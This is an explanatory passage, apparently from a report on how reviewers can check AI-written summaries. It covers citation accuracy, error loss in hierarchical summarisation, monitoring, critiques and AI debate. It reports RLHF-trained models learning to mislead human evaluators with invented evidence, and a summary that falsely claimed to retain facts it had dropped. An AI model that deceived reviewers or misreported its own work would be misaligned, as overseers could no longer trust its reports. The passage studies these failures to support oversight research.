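*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose citations together support every claim in the sentence. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) call the second measure coverage and count a citation as correct if it supports at least one claim in its sentence.

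Suppose the login description had these five sentences.

| Sentence | Citations | Correct citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty timer caused the early logouts. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The timer restarts on every click, and customers see a warning first. | 1 | 1 (for the clicks only) | No |
| The fix also covers the mobile app. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| New tests cover expired sessions. | 1 | 0 | No |
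| The fix works in all supported browsers. | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the five citations are correct, so precision is 60%. Two of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 40%. Low precision wastes the engineer's time on useless links, while low recall leaves her to search the diff herself. The agent could raise precision to 100% by providing citations only for the first sentence, but recall would then fall to 20%.

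How a system adds citations affects both measures. Worledge and colleagues had 31 people judge answers to 480 questions. When GPT-4 wrote from quotations it had already selected, precision was between 95% and 100%. When a Google tool added citations to GPT-4's finished answers, only 43% of sentences had full support. For Google's Gemini, which also added at least some citations afterwards, the figure was 15%. The judges still rated Gemini's answers about as useful as those with far better citations. All of these systems date from 2024.

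Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found some advantages in adding citations after writing an answer rather than while writing it. They mostly tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Human judges found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% for citing while writing. On a set of short factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the right citations (27% against 74%). The 94% and 27% are hard to reconcile, because missing citations already lower the correctness score under the study's definition, so the results are probably best treated as a rough guide.

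### How much text a link points to

A correct citation to a ninety-page contract may still save the reader very little work. How much she has to read depends on how narrowly the link identifies both the claim and the text that supports it.

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight any phrase in the AI's text and finds the source passages that support it. Suppose she highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about labelling genetically modified food. The system first replaces "they" with "consumers" so that the phrase makes sense alone. A language model then searches the source for the words that support the rewritten claim. If the same sentence also claims that labels would reduce distrust, the reader doesn't have to look at the evidence for that.

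Hirsch and colleagues used summaries with human-made links to estimate how many characters a reader would have to read at each level of detail. The table gives the averages.

| What the link shows | To check one fact | To check a whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passages | 128 | 231 |
| Full source sentences | 279 | 485 |
| Whole documents | 4,680 | 7,227 |

At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, the range is from about five seconds to five minutes. Most of the saving comes from linking to sentences instead of documents. Letting the reader pick out a single fact saves a few more seconds. (The paper's text claims a 54% reduction for this last step, but its table implies 45%.)

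Links to short passages can also leave out needed evidence. In a small hand check of summaries, the full source documents supported about 92% of facts, but the passages the system picked out supported only 39%. For answers to questions, the figures were 91% and 60%. The system often left out context. For example, it found the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but not the words showing that the hearing was for the Supreme Court. Readers would either reject many supported claims or have to read beyond the highlighted passages and lose some of the time saved. Hirsch and colleagues simulated the highlighting with GPT-4o and did not time any readers.

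### Working links and unsupported claims

*Research agents* search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and tested the citations in the models' reports. Software first checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models.

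| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A hurried reader who opens a link and sees a relevant page may well assume that the claim is right.

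Some of the claims that failed may still be true, because a claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage applied to every uncited sentence before it, which may count against a model that meant to cite only the last sentence. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Newer models may do better, and summarizing one supplied document is easier than writing a report from the whole web.

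More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times two of the models could use their tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. A long report with many working links may therefore look more thorough than a short one but be less reliable.

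Even a citation that supports its claim may point to the wrong kind of evidence. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) treats citing the right kind of evidence as a separate requirement, because sources can contradict each other or go out of date. In the login example, the claim about tests might link to a code comment that reads "tests added for expired sessions". The comment supports the claim, but the same agent wrote both, so the engineer needs a link to the test itself.

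### Checking speed and errors found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy. They asked 60 people to decide whether AI-written reports of basketball games agreed with tables of statistics. Each person judged four reports. In two of them, hovering over a number showed the table cell it came from. The other two had no links. Some reports contained one wrong number, which was off by at most two. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

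With links, people took 20% less time on average and found errors equally often, which is a good result for a reviewer. They also felt 5% more confident and rated the task 14% easier. Links might still raise the catch rate, because the experiment, with about 120 judgements of each kind, could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

The errors may also have been unusually hard to catch by checking the links. The researchers created each one by swapping the reference to a cell, so the wrong number still matched the cell it linked to. A player who scored 30 points might appear with 28, linked to a teammate's 28. To catch this, a reader had to notice that the link led to the wrong player. Links might help more when the number doesn't match the linked cell, which is much easier to see.

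Wording also affects how long a check takes. Worledge and colleagues timed people as they decided whether citations supported each sentence. Rewording a quotation without changing its meaning made checking take more than 40% longer, and the most freely worded text took up to three times as long to check as quotations. Readers only have to make sure that a quotation isn't out of context, but they also have to decide whether new wording means the same thing as the source.

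But people found the reworded answers more useful, partly because they were shorter. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 produced nine quotations in one version and four sentences in another. Even if each sentence took twice as long to check as a quotation, checking all four would be slightly quicker than checking all nine quotations. Quotations therefore seem best when the reader wants to check a few important claims, and their advantage may disappear if she checks everything. Worledge and colleagues tested only whether people made judgements faster with quotations, not whether those judgements were more accurate.

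### How often readers open citations

People searching the web almost never open the sources that an AI summary cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary led to a click on a cited source, though the study counted only the first three links in each summary. Someone looking up a film's release date has far less reason to check the source than an engineer approving a change to a login system.

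People who have a reason to check citations open more of them, but still only a minority of them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates of checking were highest for ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with an AI that showed them about 26 citations. Those who had to click to see a citation's content clicked about four times on average.

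According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI summaries on medical questions average 283 words, and those with citations cite an average of 8.5 sources. Reading a summary of average length takes about 70 seconds. Also spending one minute on each source would make the task about eight times as long.

Better design can help somewhat. The students hovered more than they clicked, which suggests that people will look at evidence if it takes less effort. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers opened a median of two source papers with an ordinary document chatbot, and more with an interface that shows the evidence step by step. But clinicians in the study by Verma and colleagues answered most questions from the summary alone, even though they had references to the original notes.

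*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people who checked an answer's citations trusted it less. Checking seems to have made them more sceptical, although they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked citations that were random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

### What a spot check can establish

A reviewer who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If 2% of a tool's claims are false, the chance that ten random claims are all true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A reviewer who checks ten claims will therefore find a false one only about 18% of the time.

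She can also work backwards from a clean result. Suppose she checks 30 claims and finds nothing wrong. The highest false rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 30 clean checks 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives *p* = 9.5%, so nearly one claim in ten could still be false. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives almost the same answer.

| Random checks | Chance of finding a false claim if 2% are false | Highest plausible false rate if all checks are clean |
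|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 30 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 149 | 95% | 2.0% |

At a minute each, 149 checks would take about two and a half hours, or about two hours if links saved 20% of that time. Exposing a bad tool takes far fewer checks. If 23% of citations fail to support their claims, as with the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested, ten checks will find at least one failure 93% of the time.

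These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim she checks. If she recognises only 70% of them, ten checks succeed 13% of the time instead of 18%. The figures also assume that she picks claims at random. Checking the first few is easier, but those may be the most reliable part of a long summary, as Yang and colleagues found.

If a single summary has one false claim among 20, however, checking ten at random finds it only half the time, which is poor protection for a decision that depends on that claim. An engineer with an eight-sentence description should probably check all of it. With a long summary, she could check the claims that would change her decision, but even if those were all correct, she would know little about the rest.

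Citations help a reviewer check only the claims that a summary makes. Even if the agent in the five-sentence example corrected every citation and added the missing ones, reaching 100% for both precision and recall, the description would still omit the thirty-day sessions.

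## What happens to errors when summaries are themselves summarised?

When an AI system summarises its own summaries, it can lose facts or add mistakes in each round, and later rounds usually can't correct these errors because they no longer have the source. Facts that look trivial on their own are especially likely to disappear. But summarising many summaries together can reveal patterns that no single text shows.

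### Splitting, summarising and merging

In hierarchical summarisation, the model first summarises each part of the source separately. It then merges groups of neighbouring summaries, round after round, until only one is left.

Suppose a source has 1,000 parts and the system merges ten summaries at a time. The first round produces 1,000 summaries, and three rounds of merging reduce them to 100, then 10, then 1. A fact has to survive all four rounds to reach the final summary. If each round keeps it with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of surviving is

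0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A reviewer who needs five such facts would find all of them only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Merging two summaries at a time would take ten rounds instead of three, and the fact's chance of surviving would fall to 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. Larger merges are harder to do well, though. *IOAgent* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses why programs on supercomputers read and write data slowly. The tool merges its findings in pairs because existing models could not reliably combine more than two at once.

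The main alternative is a running summary, which the model updates after reading each part. A fact in the first of 1,000 parts then has to survive 1,000 rounds, and for the same 81% chance of surviving, each round would have to keep it with probability 0.9998. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) favours merging for this reason. With merging, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so 10,000 parts would need one more round than 1,000.

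### Facts that look trivial in their own part

A 0.95 chance of surviving a merge is realistic only for facts that the model ranks near the top every time. A merge that turns ten summaries into one of about the same length has room for roughly a tenth of their contents. After three rounds of such merges, about one in a thousand of the facts in the first summaries is left.

Longer summaries would leave more room for detail, but models don't always use it well. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) tests summaries of different lengths by having a model answer broad and detailed questions from the summary alone. Small models did about as well as larger ones on summaries under 300 words, but used the extra space less effectively beyond 500 words.

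Losses are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the model always drops the same 5% of the important facts. After four rounds 95% would survive, compared with 81% if each round dropped facts at random, but running the whole process again would not recover any of the lost facts. With random losses, two separate runs would both miss a given fact only about 3% of the time.

*MaxIM* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the information lost over repeated updates is at most the number of updates times the largest loss in any single update. Similarly, if each round of summarising loses at most 5% of the original facts, four rounds lose at most 20%, whether or not the losses are independent. After 20 rounds the limit reaches 100%, so all the original facts could be lost.

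For a reviewer, it matters more which facts disappear. A fact is most at risk when its importance depends on something in another part of the source. Suppose the system splits the record of the login fix into 1,000 parts. In part 112, the agent lengthens sessions to thirty days, and in part 640 it removes the button that logs a customer out of every device. Each change might look too minor to mention. Together they could leave a customer whose phone is stolen unable to lock the thief out for a month. A merge can connect the two changes only if the summaries it combines mention both, and the system has to decide whether to keep each change without seeing the other.

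*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that a model condensing text drops exact values, exceptions and edge cases first. The change from one hour to thirty days is a change in an exact value.

In an experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), the losses were far from random. An agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited a large program in two long runs, during which the system replaced its history with a summary 246 times. The researcher had planted ten facts, and every summary contained either all ten or none. In one run, a tool put the facts back after every summary, so the model had them in front of it each time, but it still omitted all ten from 85 of 138 summaries.

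Two runs with a small model are weak evidence, and the model may have treated the ten facts as one item because they formed a block. Still, one summary from the pilot included the statement that the agent had kept all ten facts, even though the summary contained none of them, which is a warning to anyone who relies on a summary's description of itself.

### Three studies of book summaries

OpenAI used book summaries to test *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily evaluate themselves. A person needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) instead trained GPT-3 on people's judgements of single steps. The system split a book into about 200 passages and usually needed four rounds of summarising to reach one summary. People wrote or compared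 summaries for one step at a time, and each step took less than a fiftieth as long as reading and summarising the book.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which they attribute to errors accumulating from round to round.

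People judged each merged summary only against the summaries that went into it, so they could approve a mistake from an earlier round. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person judging the next summary up would have found "marriage" in the input and accepted the claim.

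Wu and colleagues suggest that letting people consult the book could have helped, though it would have made their task harder. People also agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Human judgement may therefore become less reliable towards the top of the tree, where each summary covers more of the book.

Two years later, in *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four people mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books. Omissions were the most common problem and made up about 57% of the errors in merged summaries, calculated from the published rates. For example, one summary mentioned that "a mysterious man" introduced the hero to something called Arrivalism, but left readers wondering who he was. The four readers did not have the books, so they could notice only omissions that left a visible gap, and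 would have missed one that removed both the man and Arrivalism.

The readers marked 353 errors in merged summaries and 840 in running summaries, although they usually preferred the running summaries for their detail. The number of rounds may explain part of the difference. When Chang and colleagues had the model Claude 2 read 88,000 tokens at a time instead of 2,048, a running summary of an average book needed about 3 rounds instead of 93. The share of sentences that GPT-4 rated as free of confusing passages rose from 79% to 91%. For merged summaries, the share was about 90% at both sizes.

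A clear summary can still be wrong, and only someone who knows the book can tell. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had already read recent fiction for pleasure checked 3,158 claims in 130 summaries of 26 books. The share of faithful claims ranged from 69% for Mixtral to 91% for Claude 3 Opus, and only five summaries were faithful throughout. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

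About half of the unfaithful claims could be disproved only by indirect reasoning, such as noticing that a relationship described as tense in the summary was merely protective in the book. Looking up a single passage would not expose such errors. Even with the entire book to read, the best AI checker scored only 0.58 out of 1 at identifying unfaithful claims.

These results don't show how much merging contributed to the problems. Claude 3 Opus could process 180,000 tokens at a time and the average book had 121,000, so it could often summarise a whole book without merging. GPT-4 summarised books in parts of 2,048 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in parts of 100,000, yet about 78% of claims were faithful for both models. Readers complained of omissions in 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 65% of GPT-4's. The two models differ in other ways, but this comparison gives no sign that GPT-4's extra merging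 did harm.

### Returning to the source at each merge

Merging summaries can, in principle, make a misstatement worse. If one summary wrongly mentions a marriage proposal, the next might add that the heroine is considering it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion grew as models repeatedly processed the same text, though it mainly tested chains of translations.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to prevent this by giving the model passages from the source at each merge. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models to summarise court documents and recent novels. In the most successful version, a separate program picked out key sentences from each part of the source, and the model received them alongside the summaries it was merging.

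The researchers then checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand.

| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging summaries with source sentences as support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Reading as much of the book as fits at once | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging summaries alone | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging source sentences alone | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

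The support seems to have helped, but the percentages would fit summaries of about 22 claims each, which would make the gain over ordinary merging only three claims. Ordinary merging was also about as accurate as reading the book in one go, so this check gives little evidence that merging amplifies errors. Using source sentences without summaries gave the worst results, perhaps because the sentences were hard to follow out of context.

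Automatic scores only partly agree with the hand check. Scores that compare the output with an expert's summary were also higher when summaries were combined with source sentences. Scores that compare the output with the source were higher for source passages alone, but they may only reflect how closely the wording follows the original.

Software can also check each claim before passing it on. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a system that searches an agent's history for evidence of each entry in its summary and deletes the entries it can't support. The study traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was acting on a specific entry in its summary. Deleting entries can remove misstatements, but it can't restore anything that an earlier round left out.

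Extra rounds of summarising can reduce misstatements but increase omissions. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed individual claims through chains of AI models and found that a longer chain removed more unsupported claims but also lost more true ones. A reviewer who measured only faithfulness would conclude that the longer chain was better.

### Longer context windows

A *context window* is the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-3 had a window of about 2,000 tokens in 2021. Several current models can take a million, or roughly 750,000 words, which is enough for almost any novel or contract. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) observes that, with longer windows, merging seemed necessary only for very long material.

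A model can summarise a text badly even when the whole text fits in its context window. When Deng and colleagues gave models entire novels, faithfulness scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 out of 1, much lower than in tests with short texts. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of 25 famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. AI judges usually preferred those based on the text, but for some books, including *Ulysses* and *Hamlet*, the summaries from memory often did better. *Hamlet* is short, so length can't fully explain these results.

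Agents also produce more text than any context window can hold. When an agent's history nearly fills the window, the software around it usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary, a process called *context compaction*. As with a running summary, an instruction from the start of a long job is lost if any round of summarising omits it.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how well rules survive repeated summarising, or compaction. They had agents recreate two existing programs under three rules (don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation). On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Some rules must have been much more likely to survive than others, or some models much better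 at keeping them, because if each rule had independently had a two-thirds chance of surviving each round, only about 2% would have been left after ten (0.67¹⁰). The models did differ a lot.

The loss was hard to detect from the quality of the finished work. For the two models with million-token windows, quality scores barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent. The agents could recover the state of the work by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

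Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions between developers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Suppose the engineer's colleague had told the agent at the outset not to change how long sessions last. If compaction dropped that instruction, the agent could lengthen the sessions and write an honest description that did not mention breaking a rule, because it no longer had the rule.

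### Finding patterns across many interactions

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to look for misuse of its AI, which shows what the method can add as well as lose. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how its safety team monitored the use of this capability.

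Ordinary monitoring software examines one interaction at a time and scores it for known kinds of harm. That works badly for detecting a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. A single request to click a button on a website looks like routine testing. Only a long series of such requests from the same user suggests fraud, so even a perfect check of each interaction could miss it.

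Anthropic's system first has Claude write an *interaction summary* of each exchange, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots, to a few hundred. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. Recording these every time should help ordinary-looking facts reach the next level of summary, where they may turn out to matter.

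Claude then reads hundreds of interaction summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This summary describes the kinds of activity, analyses possible harms, cites representative interactions, and assigns a level of harm that helps decide which users a person should review. The instructions list known harms but also tell Claude to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. Claude flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

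The human reviewer starts with the usage summary. If she agrees that it suggests a violation, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The citations let her check the model's evidence quickly, but the model chose them to support its conclusion. The random sample can show whether the cited interactions are typical. If she confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user. Apart from known testers, the worst misuse the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

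Members of the safety team compared interaction summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. These figures include summaries with minor faults, and the raters were assessing their own company's system. Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries harder to measure because those summaries contain broader inferences. They give no such figures for them, saying only that usage summaries proved highly reliable in practice.

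An error rate of a few per cent matters much less for a repeated pattern than for a single event. If a click farm's activity spans 300 interactions and 4% of their summaries are inaccurate, the other 288 summaries should still reveal it. If somebody asks once about buying explosives, one bad summary may hide the request completely.

Code review could benefit similarly. Forty pull requests might each loosen one security check slightly, and forty reviewers might reasonably approve them. A summary of all forty descriptions could reveal the trend, provided each description mentioned its change.

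The human review that Sumers and colleagues describe is better at catching false alarms than missed cases. Reviewers read the original exchanges only after a usage summary raises a concern, so they would not discover misuse by a user whose summary looked harmless. Anthropic could look for such cases by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but the researchers note that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns.

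## Do critiques and debates serve a reviewer better than a single summary?

Critiques, which list possible faults in a piece of work, have helped people find more errors in about the same time. Debates between two AI systems have helped mainly when the person judging could not read the source. Both methods address a weakness of relying on a single summary, whose author decides what the reviewer sees.

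### Training on approval

Training can make this weakness worse. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train AI models, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. A mistake that the raters overlook doesn't lower the model's score, and a convincing defence of the mistake may even raise it.

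Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made small models better at winning people's approval but hardly more accurate. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a short program. They approved 48% of the trained models' wrong programs, compared with 30% before training. Approval of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41–47% to 65–70%. People spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

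The trained models contradicted themselves less often when defending wrong answers, which left reviewers with fewer clues for rejecting those answers. People also found the models' invented evidence more convincing. The models' programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that people wrote. This is less surprising given that the training simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed its two easiest tests. Models rewarded for correctness itself misled people far less.

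AI systems have also out-persuaded professional canvassers and championship debaters in text conversations, apparently by supplying more information faster (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

### Critiques

A critic model reads the source and the work, then points out possible problems. For the login fix, it might flag that the description omits the thirty-day sessions.

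The early experiments come from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked paid reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some reviewers also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

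Reviewers given critiques listed about 50% more faults. The most informative test used summaries deliberately written to contain a fault that was hard to spot. Reviewers found 27% of these faults without help and 45% with critiques. They took about the same time either way, apart from the extra minutes they spent writing down more faults. About the same share of their criticisms were valid (73% without help and 71% with it), so they were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

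Most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing from the summary, so critiques can help reviewers notice omissions. Links to the source can't do this. But reviewers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted faults, in texts of at most about 3,000 words.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. Paid programmers planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated AI critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. This was also RLHF, but the raters knew where the bug was, so they could tell when a convincing critique had missed it.

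CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than experienced programmers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. The models also raised more false alarms, including nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews were more complete than those programmers wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than those CriticGPT wrote alone.

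McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people rechecked flawless answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

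The code in these tests was short, and no change spanned several files, so the results may not carry over to a 38-file pull request. Meta's more recent system for ranking risky regions, tested on real changes, usually missed the known problem.

### Debates the judge can and cannot check

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge (a person or a weaker model) chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For the login fix, one system would argue for merging the change and the other would argue against it. A one-sided explanation can leave out the thirty-day sessions, but the system arguing against the merge would have a strong reason to mention them.

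The first experiments with human judges used arguments written by people and were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Quotations from the story improved accuracy, but adding an argument for each of two answers did not improve it further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. People chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% with quotations alone, a difference that was not significant.

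Two later experiments with similar stories had better results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly university debaters to argue for the answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models argue instead. Both experiments compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

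| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | The story, for a limited time, plus quotations | Only quotations that the debaters chose | Only quotations that the debaters chose |
| Rounds of argument | One, then two | As many as the judge wanted, at a small cost in points | Three |
| Comparison | The same material without arguments | A single adviser | A single adviser, or no help |
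| Result | No improvement | 84% correct, against 74% | 88% correct, against 78% and 60% |

The number of rounds probably doesn't explain the difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was equally accurate after one round of debate as after two. On hard questions, accuracy was 65.7% with debate, 62.0% when the judge read separate arguments for both answers, and 56.7% with a single adviser. Reading arguments for both answers, without replies, therefore accounted for most of debate's gain over a single adviser.

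A more likely explanation is that the judges in the first two experiments already had the key quotations and could look at the story, so arguments had little to add. In the later experiments, the judges depended on the debaters for all their evidence. An engineer with the diff open is more like the first group, but she would be more like the second if she had to review millions of words of agent transcripts.

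The comparison with a single adviser is also biased towards debate, because that adviser is wrong half the time. Agents sometimes misdescribe their code, but far less often than that, so relying on one description is less risky than relying on the adviser.

The best argument for debate is that it can benefit from more persuasive models. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. When people made the arguments, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but this was not true when GPT-4 made them. If skill continues to help the honest side more, debate will become more useful as models improve.

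### Recent tests with human judges

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was usually right, a setup closer to ordinary review. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An older OpenAI model had answered three of the four correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

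People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The model alone scored 75%. People without the arguments did significantly worse than that, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer needs help most, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, however, the arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate.

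Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, though the researchers count it as support. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates on the claims they had read about, and the number who were right rose from 38 to 53. With two possible answers, 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start well below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

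Majority votes were somewhat more accurate, at 62.5%, but a team would need several reviewers for each decision. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the same pool, so a team could recheck the less confident decisions first. That approach would have worked poorly with the redesigned agent display described earlier.

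Replacing the human judge with an AI has mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate significantly helped some AI judges, left others about the same and made at least one much worse.

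The premise that lies are harder to defend is also in some doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure of the answer. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. This suggests that an unsure reviewer can't count on noticing a falsehood unless the opposing system exposes it, though the study didn't test debate, since nobody argued the other side.

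Debate may also become less reliable as the systems under review grow more capable than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can train the model to make its own work easier to check instead of adding a second text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three roles in repeated rounds. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" *prover* learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted. A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

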